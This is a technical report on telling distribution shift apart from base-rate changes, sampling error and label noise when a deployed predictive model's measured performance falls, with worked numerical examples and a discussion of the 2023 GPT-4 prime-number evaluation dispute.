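# Telling distribution shift from changes in label noise and predictability when a model's measured performance falls over time

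## What a fall in measured performance can mean

Model monitoring means measuring how well a predictive model works after an organisation starts using it. For example, a bank might train a model on past loans to estimate the chance that a new borrower will default, then keep the model fixed as new applications come in. Months later, the bank learns which borrowers defaulted, and its analysts compare these outcomes, called labels, with the predictions to calculate a score for each period. A fall in the score has several possible explanations, of which an outdated model is the most obvious.

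*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists questions collected from practitioners at workshops, including how to detect when a model becomes stale. This is harder when labels arrive late. In card fraud they arrive after days or weeks, when customers report charges they did not make. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait at months to years for insurance claims and at years for some clinical predictions. Some labels never arrive. A lender sees repayment only on the loans it approved, so the model's own decisions help determine which cases can be used to score it. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that a naive score on those cases is biased.

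In this report, the deployed model is the fixed model being evaluated. The earlier period is the span its training data came from, and the later period is the span whose score is in question. The raw drop is the model's earlier score minus its later score.

### What can change between the periods

A model receives inputs, such as a borrower's income, age and past arrears, and predicts an outcome, such as whether the borrower defaults. Distribution shift is any change between periods in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, meaning how often each combination of the two occurs. It has two basic forms, which often occur together.

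Covariate shift is a change in how often each kind of input occurs, while the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. For example, a lender that starts advertising to students will get more student applicants, even if students default no more often than before. Conditional shift, which many papers call concept drift, is a change in the distribution of outcomes for the same inputs. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a revised treatment protocol, which can change how patients with the same recorded features fare. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists changes in measurement error, user behaviour and unrecorded factors among the causes of conditional shift. Either form can change the base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs.

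"Inputs" has to mean inputs as the model receives them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. A database join fails, and the pipeline records zero listening activity for subscribers who still listen as much as before. Previously, subscribers with a recorded zero were inactive and likely to leave. Now many of them are active and likely to stay, so the departure rate among recorded zeros falls. For the model this is conditional shift, although no customer has changed behaviour, and the remedy is to fix the join.

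Measured performance can also fall because of label noise, which means errors in the recorded outcome rather than real unpredictability in the true one. For example, a fraud that the customer never notices is recorded as a genuine purchase. Leest and colleagues leave label recording out of their study because it affects only how performance is measured. That is reasonable for their purposes, but recording errors can still explain a fall in measured performance. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the label at each input as a random draw, and notes that this allows for both label noise and hidden influences on the outcome. Both appear as a spread of labels at the same input, so the data alone doesn't separate label noise from real unpredictability.

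### The loss at a single input

With squared loss, we can use algebra to work out how much of a bad score is due to the model. Squared loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A fall in performance appears as a rise in this loss.

Fix one input. Let q be the model's prediction there, Y the outcome, and m the true mean of Y, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the true probability. The error splits in two:

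Y − q = (Y − m) + (m − q)

Squaring gives

(Y − q)² = (Y − m)² + 2(Y − m)(m − q) + (m − q)²

Now average over the outcomes that can occur at this input. The quantity m − q is a constant, and Y − m averages to zero because m is the mean of Y, so the middle term vanishes. What remains is

expected loss = Var(Y) + (m − q)²

the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean. *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (2017) reaches the same line by expanding the square and then adding and subtracting the square of Y's mean. For a yes-or-no outcome the variance is m(1 − m), which is largest when m is one half.

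The variance does not depend on q. Its average over all inputs is the irreducible error, also called Bayes error, which is the expected loss of the best possible predictor given the available inputs. The average squared distance is the excess error, which a better model could remove.

According to *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024), this split holds for any proper scoring rule, not just squared loss. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. For cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers minimise in training, the irreducible term is the entropy of the true probabilities and the excess term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For absolute error, the best prediction is a median, but *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that missing it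 by the same distance can add a lot or a little to the average loss, depending on how many outcomes lie in between.

With ordinary data, such as a loan book, the true class probabilities are unknown, so we can measure only the sum of irreducible and excess error. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately by building image generators for cats, dogs and wild animals whose true class probabilities they could compute. The irreducible cross-entropy was 0.012 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and the excess error of one standard network, ResNet-18, fell from 0.160 to 0.026 as its training set grew from 100 images to 40,000.

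### Four ways for the loss to rise

A period's loss is the average of the losses at single inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. Write w for the share of cases with a given input, v for the outcome variance there and d for the squared distance between prediction and true mean, and put a prime on the later period's values. Summing over inputs, the rise in loss is

Σ(w′ − w)v + Σ(w′ − w)d + Σw′(v′ − v) + Σw′(d′ − d)

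The first two terms come from a change in the mix of inputs, and the last two come from a change in outcomes for the same inputs. In each pair, the term with v is a change in irreducible error and the term with d is a change in excess error. Any of the terms can be negative, so two of them can cancel and leave the score flat.

A changed mix of cases raises irreducible error when it brings in more cases that are hard for any model. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021), a collection of datasets for testing models under distribution shift, gives the example of detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields. The heads are harder to pick out where the wheat grows more densely, and even a detector trained on those fields would still do worse there.

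A changed mix of inputs can also raise excess error, even though the relation the model learned still holds. Most models are approximations, fitted closely where the training data were plentiful and loosely elsewhere. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and an outcome that is positive if they have the same sign and negative otherwise. In the earlier period the first input is always below zero, so a straight-line rule that uses only the second input is always right. In the later period the first input is always above zero, and the same rule is always wrong. The model has to be replaced, although the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed and the irreducible error is zero throughout. In the paper's experiments, which covered eight kinds of classifier on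 eleven datasets, covariate shift alone lowered accuracy in every case except for two linear classifiers on one dataset.

When outcomes change for the same inputs, they can become more scattered or move away from the model's predictions. With yes-or-no outcomes, these changes usually happen together, because the probability m that the model estimates also determines the variance, m(1 − m).

An invented example has numbers small enough to check by hand. Cases fall into two groups, and group membership is the only input. In the earlier period group A makes up 80% of cases and has an outcome probability of 0.1; group B makes up 20% and has a probability of 0.5. The deployed model predicts both probabilities exactly, so it has no excess error. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in B, and the loss is

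0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122

In the later period the shares are 60% and 40%, and A's probability has risen to 0.2. The model still predicts 0.1 for A. The variance in A is now 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the squared distance is (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01, which makes a loss of 0.17 per A case. B cases cost 0.25 each, as before. The loss is

0.6 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.202

The loss has risen by 0.080, or about two thirds. Changing the shares first, with the probabilities held fixed, raises the loss from 0.122 to 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.154, so 0.032 of the rise is due to more B cases. Changing A's outcomes then adds 0.6 × (0.16 − 0.09) = 0.042 because they vary more, and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 because the model's predictions for A are wrong.

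| Source of the rise | Irreducible error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| More B cases | 0.032 | 0 |
| A's outcomes changed | 0.042 | 0.006 |

Retraining can reduce the loss by at most 0.006. Even a perfect new model, which predicts 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, would have a loss of 0.196. Someone who saw the loss rise by two thirds and expected retraining to restore the old score might well blame the new model when it didn't.

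The row totals in the table depend on which change is counted first. If the change in A's outcomes were counted before the change in mix, the outcomes would account for 0.064 of the rise and the mix for 0.016. The column totals, 0.074 for irreducible error and 0.006 for excess error, are the same in either order.

Label noise could also produce the same figures. Suppose that A's true probability stayed at 0.1, but that in the later period clerks recorded the wrong outcome, at random, in one case out of eight. The recorded share of positive outcomes in A is then 0.1 × 7/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2. In B the errors in the two directions cancel, and the recorded share stays at 0.5. Every number in the calculation above is unchanged, including the apparent gain of 0.006 from retraining. But a model retrained on these labels would predict 0.2 for A, where the true probability is 0.1, and its loss against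 the true outcomes would be 0.006 higher than that of the model it replaced.

### Two meanings of genuine shift

When analysts ask whether a drop reflects "genuine shift", some mean that the distribution has changed and others mean that the model has become wrong. In the two-group example, the shift is large in the first sense, because the mix of cases and A's outcomes both changed considerably, but very small (0.006) in the second.

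Much of the literature uses the first meaning. Hinder and colleagues, for instance, define drift as a difference between the distributions at different times. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) uses the second. It counts a prediction task as shifted only if the historical model is no longer optimal, which it tests by comparing that model with one trained on the later year. The study found 98 such shifts among 1,010 tasks drawn from claims between 2015 and 2020. It also ran the test that most people would try first, which checks only whether the old model's score fell from one year to the next. That test flagged 72 tasks, 35 of which were not shifts under the study's definition, and missed 61 of the 98 shifts.

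One false alarm concerned a blood-clotting test. The 2017 model did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a model trained on 2018 data did about as badly. The simple test overlooked colonoscopy in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when the share of patients who had the procedure fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 2019 model scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data scored far higher still. The exact counts depend on the choice of model (logistic regression) and metric (AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones), and the 61 cases are misses only if one accepts the definition. But those choices alone probably don't explain so large a mismatch.

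A model can become wrong without any change in its score. In the two-group example, if B's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.3 while everything else stays at its earlier value, the model's forecast of 0.5 is 0.2 too high for a fifth of all cases. The variance in B falls to 0.21 and the squared distance rises to 0.04, so the loss per B case is still 0.25. A forecast of 0.5 gives that loss whichever way the outcome goes.

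Research on alarms for deployed models often focuses on harmful shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the term for a change that causes an excessive degradation in a fixed model's performance, and *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) likewise separates harmful from benign shifts by whether the model does significantly worse. By that definition, an increase in B cases could be harmful by itself, even though every prediction is still correct and no retraining would help. Detecting such a shift is still useful, because a lender whose forecasts have become less informative may need larger reserves, whatever the cause.

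Two methods can therefore divide the same drop differently and both be correct about what they measure. A procedure for credit-risk models in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) subtracts what changed composition and covariate shift can explain, then attributes the rest to "intrinsic model degradation". It works on a different statistic, but the same rule applied to the loss in the two-group example would label 0.048 as degradation, and no model could recover seven eighths of that. Cai and colleagues also divide a drop between changed inputs and changed outcomes, which correspond to the rows of the table, but the decision to retrain depends on the columns. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) makes a related distinction between estimating a given model's current loss and finding which of several candidate models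 has the smallest loss.

Hinder and colleagues proved that a fixed model's loss rises if and only if a newly trained model would beat it, provided that the best achievable loss is the same in both periods and the training method gets arbitrarily close to the best model given enough data. They also show that when the best achievable loss changes, the score can mislead in either direction about whether to retrain. Requiring a constant best loss is a strong condition. In the two-group example, the best achievable loss rose from 0.122 to 0.196, and an analyst who had only the scores could not have detected the change.

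### Irreducible with which inputs?

"Irreducible" means irreducible for a predictor that has only the given inputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with two classes that overlap along a single feature, so that no rule based on that feature can tell them apart in the overlap. Adding a second feature separates them completely. Uncertainty that more data cannot remove is usually called "aleatoric", and uncertainty that more data can remove is called "epistemic". According to the paper, changing the set-up can turn either kind into the other.

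Suppose group B consists of two equal halves, with outcome probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the organisation starts to collect a feature that distinguishes them. The variance within each half is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the undivided group. Since B makes up 40% of cases, the best achievable loss falls by 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.09) = 0.064. This is more than ten times what retraining on the old inputs could regain, and it would bring the loss most of the way back to its earlier level. Conversely, if a supplier stops providing a useful field, irreducible error rises even though the process that produces the outcomes has not changed.

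New features lower irreducible error on average, but not in every case. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a property whose recorded features make a sale look almost impossible, until a new feature shows that it is a Park Avenue penthouse and the predicted probability moves towards one half. The model's forecast for this case is now less certain. But if the true chance of sale for such properties is one half, the expected squared loss on each falls from about 0.5 under the old near-zero forecast to 0.25 under the new one.

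## Ruling out sampling error and changes in the base rate

A raw drop may be due to chance or to a change in the base rate. These explanations are worth checking first because the checks need only the predictions and labels the analyst already has.

### Sampling error

A month's accuracy is an estimate from however many labels came in. If a model is right with probability p on each of n independent cases, the standard error of its measured accuracy, meaning the typical size of the chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 90% accuracy and 1,000 labels that is 0.95 points. A drop compares two months, each with its own error, and the variances add:

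√(0.09/1,000 + 0.09/1,000) = 0.0134

or about 1.3 points. A fall from 90% to 88% is only one and a half times that. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a fall at least as large about 7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from a gain of 0.7 points to a fall of 4.7, so the result is weak evidence of decline and no evidence of stability either.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on testing language models, suggests calculating the minimum detectable effect before deciding whether a test is worth running. This is the smallest difference that a test of a given size would usually detect. With the conventional 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection, it is 2.8 standard errors, which for 1,000 labels a month is 3.8 points. Detecting a 2-point fall would take about 3,500 labels a month.

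Sampling error is larger when the outcome is rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 cases are positive and the model flags 80% of them, that true positive rate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that errors from small test sets are often large enough to matter when one class is rare.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but often they aren't. One customer may account for many transactions, and a model that gets one of them wrong tends to get the others wrong too. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a constructed example with 700 segments of data from 10 people. The classifier, using a majority vote over each person's segments, was right about 7 of the 10, and the 95% interval for that accuracy ran from 35% to 93%. Treating the 70% as a score on 700 independent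 cases would give an interval of about 67% to 73%.

The earlier score may have been too high. Suppose the organisation chose the model because it did best of ten candidates on one test set. If all ten were equally good and the sampling errors in their scores were independent, the top score would be about 1.5 points above the model's true performance on average. Models scored on the same cases have correlated sampling errors, so the real overestimate is smaller, but the team should still expect the score to fall somewhat after launch.

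### Seasons and repeated tests

When an analyst compares neighbouring months, a seasonal change in the base rate can look like a decline in the model. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on computer-aided detection of early cancer in the oesophagus, lists season among the common causes of changes in disease prevalence, the medical term for the base rate. To check for a seasonal effect, the analyst can compare this year's drop in score from December to January with last year's. If the model was not yet in use, the analyst can run it on archived cases from those months that were not in its training data. But this comparison uses four monthly scores instead of two, which raises the standard error from 1.3 points to 1.9, and a single previous year is weak evidence of a seasonal pattern.

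Testing every month also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the model never changes and the tests are independent, twelve monthly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of producing at least one alarm. Reacting instead to every fall of 2 points or more raises that chance to about 57%. Splitting the data by region or product adds more tests, and testing twenty segments produces an average of one false alarm a month. Dividing each monthly test's 5% false-alarm rate by twelve keeps the yearly risk at about 5%, but raises the change needed for an alarm from 2.6 points to 3.8. Sequential alarms, which are designed for continuous monitoring, are an alternative.

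### How each metric responds to the base rate

Suppose a model flags 80% of positive cases and 5% of negative ones (its false positive rate). Out of 10,000 cases with a base rate of 10%, it flags 800 of the 1,000 positives and 450 of the 9,000 negatives. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, is 800/1,250, or 64%. The model is also right about the 8,550 negatives it doesn't flag, so its accuracy is (800 + 8,550)/10,000, or 93.5%.

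If the base rate now falls to 5% and the model's accuracy within each class stays the same, it flags 400 of 500 positives and 475 of 9,500 negatives. Precision drops sharply to 400/875, or 46%, while accuracy rises slightly to (400 + 9,025)/10,000, or 94.3%.

Computing some other metrics requires forecasts as well as flags. Suppose the model gives a probability of 64% to every flagged case and 2.3% to every other case. These probabilities match the outcome frequencies in the two groups when the base rate is 10%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision across all flagging thresholds. The Brier score is the squared loss from the previous section, and log loss is cross-entropy. Lower is better for both.

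| Metric | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| Precision | 64% | 46% |
| F1 | 71% | 58% |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Log loss | 0.177 | 0.125 |

Precision, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve all fall because there are fewer true positives and about as many false positives. Accuracy is the average of the model's success rates on the two classes, weighted by each class's share of the data, so it moves towards the rate for the class whose share has grown. Here the share of negatives has grown, and the model classifies 95% of them correctly. If the model had done better on positives than on negatives, accuracy would have fallen. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, conclude that comparing accuracy between samples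 with different base rates is generally not meaningful.

The Brier score and log loss are weighted averages too. In the example, the Brier loss is 0.295 for a positive case and 0.021 for a negative one, so the score improves as positives become rarer. AUC does not change, because it is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, which doesn't depend on the shares of the two classes.

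Large changes in the base rate have large effects on precision. In a scenario constructed by Baygin and colleagues, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.884 to 0.354 as the base rate went from 50% to 1%, while AUC stayed at 0.866. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports measured results for a detector that had an average precision of 95.5% on two pools of data where almost all examples were positive, but only 18.3% on a third where the base rate was 10.5%. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%, but that calculation used the true positive rate measured in the third pool, so it helps explain the low precision but is weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast it.

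### Skill scores

A skill score measures how much better the model does than a forecaster who knows only the base rate:

skill = 1 − (model's loss / loss of the constant forecast)

For numerical outcomes, R² does this with squared error, comparing the model with a constant prediction of the mean. For yes-or-no outcomes, always forecasting the base rate π gives a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.09 at a base rate of 10% and 0.0475 at 5%. The model's skill is therefore 1 − 0.0483/0.09 = 0.46 before the change and 1 − 0.0347/0.0475 = 0.27 after it. Skill fell even though the model's Brier score improved, because the task got easier and the baseline's score fell by a larger proportion than the model's.

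At the lower base rate, the model's accuracy is 94.3%, below the 95% from never flagging anything.

Skill scores show the change in difficulty, but they don't remove the effect of the base rate, since skill fell here even though both error rates stayed the same. Skill also depends on which constant forecast is used for comparison. The later skill is 0.31 rather than 0.27 against a forecaster who still uses the old base rate of 10%, so a report should state which constant forecast it used.

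### Reweighting to a fixed base rate

The example holds the true and false positive rates fixed. The general assumption behind this is label shift, which *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines as a change in the base rate that leaves the distribution of inputs given the outcome unchanged. The paper's motivating case is medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. An epidemic makes flu more common, but flu patients are as likely to cough as before. In the previous section's terms, label shift usually involves conditional shift, as when the epidemic raises the probability of flu given a cough.

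Under label shift, an analyst can recompute the later score at the earlier base rate. Each positive case counts as 0.10/0.05 = 2 cases, and each negative case as 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. The 400 true positives become 800, the 475 false positives become 450, and precision returns to 64%, so the change in base rate accounts for the whole drop. If the true positive rate had also fallen to 70%, raw precision would have been 42% and reweighted precision 61%, and the change in base rate would not account for the remaining 3 points.

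Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, developed this adjustment for precision, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, partly for use in monitoring. They show a fraud detection system whose area under that curve declined over time together with the fraud rate, so it was impossible to tell from the raw metric whether anything else had changed. In simulations with a million points, their adjusted metrics stayed almost flat as the base rate went from 50% to 0.1%, and fell when the two classes became harder to separate. They recommend a realistic reference rate, such as the historical average. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, adjusted metrics with a reference rate of 50% ranked models more like AUC did than like the original metrics did.

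Under label shift, the forecasts can also be corrected without retraining. The model's forecast of 64% for flagged cases is now too high, since only 46% of them are positive. Bayes' rule corrects this by multiplying the forecast odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, (0.05/0.95)/(0.10/0.90) = 0.474. The odds fall from 1.78 to 0.84, a probability of 46%. Correcting both forecasts lowers the Brier score from 0.0347 to 0.0316 and raises skill to 0.33. The uncorrected Brier score had improved despite containing this 0.0031 of excess error.

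*ARMD-Predict* (2026) tested such a correction on models that predict antibiotic resistance, training on three sites and evaluating on a fourth. Calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, improved most where the base rates differed most. AUC stayed the same because the correction doesn't change the order of the forecasts. The test used the fourth site's actual base rate, which a hospital would have to estimate in practice.

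Under label shift, the base rate π can be estimated before labels arrive. The share of cases flagged equals π × 0.80 + (1 − π) × 0.05. If that share falls from 12.5% to 8.75%, solving for π gives (0.0875 − 0.05)/0.75, or 5%. Lipton and colleagues proved that a general version of this method converges on the right answer even if the predictor is biased or uncalibrated, provided that its confusion matrix (the table of predicted against true classes) is invertible. With two classes, that means the true and false positive rates must differ. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a rival method that uses maximum likelihood and treats the model's outputs as true probabilities, so miscalibration is a bigger problem for it. Both methods assume label shift. If the model flags fewer cases because a data feed broke, they will return a base rate that looks precise but is wrong.

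### When the error rates move too

Label shift is less plausible when the inputs help to cause the outcome. For example, low income and past arrears contribute to default, and a recession that raises the default rate probably also changes the mix of incomes and arrears among defaulters. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), if outcomes cause inputs, a change in the base rate leaves AUC the same but makes the model miscalibrated. If inputs cause outcomes and the mix of inputs changes, AUC changes while the model stays calibrated.

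The two-group example from the previous section shows the second pattern. When the share of cases from the riskier group, B, doubles, AUC rises from 0.72 to 0.75, even though squared loss gets worse. AUC improves because more of the positive cases now come from B, the group the model ranks higher. If the outcome probability in group A then rises to 0.2, AUC drops to 0.67, although no model with the same inputs could rank the cases better. A fall in AUC therefore does not show that the model has become wrong, though a steady AUC is good evidence against some explanations of a drop in performance.

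Reweighting is also misleading in this example. The two changes together raise the base rate from 18% to 32%. After reweighting to a base rate of 18%, the later loss is 0.149, still 0.027 above the earlier loss. An analyst who assumed label shift would attribute that whole increase to the model, although its excess error was only 0.006.

Medical researchers call a related problem the spectrum effect: tests do better on clear-cut cases than on borderline ones, and populations differ in their mix of the two. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. In one study, of hospital patients known to be infected and patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test was right for 97% of each group. In another, of the general population, it was right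 for 72% of infected people and 92% of uninfected people. At a base rate of 10%, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's. Correcting for the base rate alone would miss this difference. The paper also cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant association between prevalence and a test's error rates.

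Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) tested the assumption further in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*. They modelled a risk marker as one of several causes of a disease and varied how common each cause was. The true positive and true negative rates did not both stay constant in any of their scenarios. In their worked example, the base rate rises from 10.9% to 17.6% and the marker's precision rises from 30% to 40%. Correcting for the base rate predicts a precision of 43%, which is much closer to the actual 40% than the uncorrected 30% is. No method was best in every scenario, but the correction lost less information than no correction when the causes tended to become more common together, which they think happens often.

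So the correction is worth making even where label shift holds only roughly, as long as the analyst checks that assumption. An analyst who has labels can easily do this by comparing the distribution of the model's scores between the two periods, separately for positive and negative cases. If both distributions are stable within sampling error, the change in base rate is enough to explain any change in the metrics above. Often at least one will have changed. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, that label drift rarely occurs in isolation.

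### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In one test, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The gap of 95 points has a standard error of about 1 point, so sampling error cannot account for it.

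But all 500 numbers were prime, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* With a base rate of 100%, accuracy equals the true positive rate, and a model that always answers "prime" scores 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". A test using only those composites would have shown a very large improvement. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, and that the paper gave no evidence of a loss of capability.

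Chen, Zaharia and Zou later reported that GPT-4's accuracy still fell on a test that included composites, from 84% in March to 51% in June. If half the numbers were composite and the answers on primes were as first reported, the March version got about 70% of the composites right and the June version nearly all of them. That looks like a real loss of ability to tell primes from composites, since the June version labeled almost every number composite.

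The two tests probably differed in the difficulty of their composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts. The later test included 16,450 and 9,175, which are obviously not prime because they end in 0 and 5. The March version could apparently recognize numbers like these as composite, but it mostly guessed on the harder ones.

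## Checking whether the recorded labels have changed

If sampling error and the base rate don't explain a drop, analysts should next check whether the labels have changed. A score can fall because outcomes are recorded differently, even if the model and the events it predicts stay the same. Annotators, the people who assign labels, may make more mistakes or follow new guidelines. An organisation may redefine the outcome, or some outcomes may not have reached the records when the analyst computes the score. Analysts should check the labels before they retrain, because a model trained on the later labels learns the new way of recording and then scores higher than the deployed model, just as it would if the world had changed.

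### Random label errors

Suppose there are two classes, the model's true accuracy is a, and each label is wrong with probability r, whatever the case and whatever the model predicted. A prediction matches the recorded label if both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − r), or if both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)r. So

measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = a + r(1 − 2a)

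With a true accuracy of 90%, a rise in r from 2% to 8% lowers measured accuracy from 88.4% to 83.6%. At 1,000 labels a month, this 4.8-point fall is about three standard errors, so an analyst would probably take it seriously.

Solving for a gives the correction:

a = (measured accuracy − r)/(1 − 2r)

For the later period this is (0.836 − 0.08)/0.84, or 90%. An analyst who assumes r is still 2% gets 85% and concludes the model has declined. In this range, each percentage point of error in r moves the corrected accuracy by about one point. An r of 8% estimated from 500 rechecked labels has a standard error of 1.2 points.

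The labels alone don't reveal r, as the earlier clerk example showed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes the same point about annotators' response frequencies, which mix their errors with the true class proportions. Like the formula above, its correction inverts error rates, but it uses separate error rates for each annotator and true class.

### Label errors that coincide with the model's errors

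The formula fails when label errors are more common on the cases that the model gets wrong. Let r₁ be the label error rate where the model is right and r₂ the rate where it is wrong. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − r₁) + (1 − a)r₂

With true accuracy still at 90% and the overall label error rate still at 8%, measured accuracy is 82% if every label error falls on a case the model gets right, and 98% if every one falls on a case it gets wrong. If label errors are instead three times as common where the model is wrong as where it is right, r₁ is 6.7% and r₂ is 20%. Measured accuracy is then 86%, and the inverse formula gives 92.9%, almost three points above the true accuracy.

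Annotators' mistakes and the model's mistakes are likely to overlap somewhat, because people and models often find the same cases hard. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) examined CIFAR-100N, a set of small images that people sorted into 100 classes, which are arranged in 20 groups of similar classes. Of the wrong labels, 35% were for another class in the correct group. If annotators had picked wrong classes at random, the share would have been about 4%.

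*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a check in which an independent labeller relabelled a classifier's test items. The classifier was wrong on 39.9% of the 37 items where the two sets of labels differed, and on 12.2% of the rest. These figures probably overstate the overlap between classifier errors and disputed labels, since "wrong" here means disagreeing with the original label, which may itself be wrong. The paper's figures imply that the classifier agreed with the independent labeller in about 12 of its 15 errors on disputed items.

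The original test labels in that study came from the same generator as the training labels. A model trained this way can learn the labeller's mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them. Suppose annotators have always mislabelled a type of case that makes up 5% of the data, and the model has learned to do the same. If new guidelines correct the mistake, measured accuracy falls by 5 percentage points. The model is no worse than before, but the new labels expose an error that retraining on the corrected labels could fix.

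If label errors vary with the input, an analyst can apply the correction separately to groups of cases. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) does this for groups of predictions with similar confidence. The method needs only the average label error rate in each group, and estimating that is much easier than finding the individual wrong labels. But the method doesn't help if label errors and model errors still coincide within a group.

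### Changes in annotators and guidelines

Annotators' consistency can decline a lot within weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three native speakers of Setswana as they labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in seven batches. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Harder tweets don't seem to explain the decline, since agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly software recognised it as Setswana. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three annotators labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The delay itself may not be the cause, because the later batches, which had the longest gaps, also fell near student deadlines, and by then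 two of the annotators were giving the same label many times in a row.

A single new annotator can have a similar effect. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators gave the same answer on 66% of items overall but on only 39% in the round when a new person joined. The two returning annotators each agreed with the newcomer barely more often than expected by chance.

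Labelling guidelines can change too. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical terms in papers on prion disease, at first left the word "brain" unlabelled and later marked it as an anatomical location. It also began to label "died" as a complication. The whole dataset follows the final rules, but if an organisation changes its rules midway and leaves the old labels alone, a model trained on those labels will score lower on data labelled under the new rules.

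Stable agreement doesn't prove that labels are stable, because annotators can change together. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to label the same texts before and after several weeks of annotating dialogues about social influence. Agreement on which influence techniques a text contained hardly changed, going from 0.319 to 0.327. But the average number of possible consequences that experts listed per text rose from 2.28 to 3.27, while non-experts listed about as many as before.

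A team can detect such changes by mixing previously labelled items into new batches without telling the annotators. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, used 80 hidden repeats per annotator. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches labelled on different days. On the repeats, that annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. This is consistent with the rise, but two changes in 80 could easily be chance, so a team would need several hundred repeats to detect a change of this size reliably.

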